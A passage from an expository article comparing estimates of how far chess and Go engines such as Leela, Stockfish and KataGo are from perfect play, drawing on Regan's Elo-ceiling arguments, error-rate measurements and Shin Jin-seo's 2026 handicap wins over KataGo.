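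Consistency checks give a minimum error rate, but only for evaluations. These rates and the tablebase error rates measure things too different to show whether Leela plays middlegames better or worse than endgames.

Researchers could make the error rates more comparable by running the consistency checks on tablebase positions. This would show what share of Leela's mistakes the checks detect, at least in endings. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

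The methods also reveal different errors. Husna and Müller found KataGo's endgame mistakes in positions where two moves differ slightly in value, while the ring attack exploits one large misjudgement that may almost never matter in ordinary games. A low error rate in one test therefore doesn't rule out a serious weakness elsewhere.

### Estimates of perfect play in chess

In *Truth From Zero?* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated that a perfect chess player would be rated no higher than 3500 or 3600. The estimate assumes that a slightly randomised version of the best programs could score at least 10 to 15 percent against any opponent. Stockfish was then rated 3226 in a leading computer championship. A player who scores 10 percent is about 380 Elo points below the opponent, and one who scores 15 percent is about 300 below. Adding these gaps to Stockfish's rating gives a limit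 of roughly 3530 to 3610.

Regan later widened the range to between 3500 and 4000 in his University at Buffalo course notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He considers it plausible that the best programs, given two hours per game plus 30 seconds per move, could score at least 25 percent against anyone. If so, no player could be rated more than about 200 points above them.

That assumption allows for quite a few mistakes. If chess is a draw, an engine can't beat a perfect player, so it would have to draw half its games to score 25 percent. If it makes 60 moves per game and its errors are independent, it could err on about 1.1 percent of moves and still play half its games without a mistake. A score of 10 percent would allow an error rate of about 2.6 percent.

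Nobody has shown that any chess engine could score 25 percent against every possible opponent. In Go, KataGo with 4,096 visits scored under 3 percent against an attacker that amateurs can beat. Regan's randomisation is meant to stop opponents from preparing for a program's exact moves. It probably wouldn't protect KataGo, because a person could repeat the ring attack without knowing how KataGo will reply. Chess engines may be safer, since a player who makes a small mistake in chess can often still draw.

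Regan also estimated the limit by measuring how players' errors shrink as their ratings rise, then extending the line to zero errors. For games from late 2024, this gave a rating of only 3193. The rate at which players choose the engine's preferred move reached 100 percent at a rating above 5000. But leading engines agree with one another on the best move only about 75 percent of the time, and the rating at which players match the engine that often falls within Regan's range. The engine analysis behind these measurements has a strength of about 3100 to 3200, and according to the University at Buffalo notes, estimates above 3100 need other evidence.

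Peter Gerdes points out in a comment on *Truth From Zero?* that perfect play may not have a single rating, because the rating depends on how the perfect player chooses among equally good moves. Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, also expects a ceiling near 4000, but does not measure the distance to perfect play.

### Estimates of perfect play in Go

Go players can express the distance in points or extra stones. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). He started with two extra stones, a lead of about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo recovered roughly 12 points in the second game and 6 in the third.

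These games compare KataGo with a person, and they don't show how far KataGo is from perfect play. It began each game in a position that was probably lost, so its two defeats don't prove that it made a mistake.

In the Go forum thread *katago Handicap games*, one contributor assumed that a perfect player could barely give a strong program two stones. In another thread, *Strength as error distribution*, a contributor guessed that the best programs lose about 10 points per game in total. Both are guesses, and by the newspaper's estimate two stones are worth considerably more than 10 points. Another contributor objected that 10 points seemed too low, and that programs play better with more time while perfect play stays the same. Any such estimate should therefore state a time limit. Against Shin, KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.
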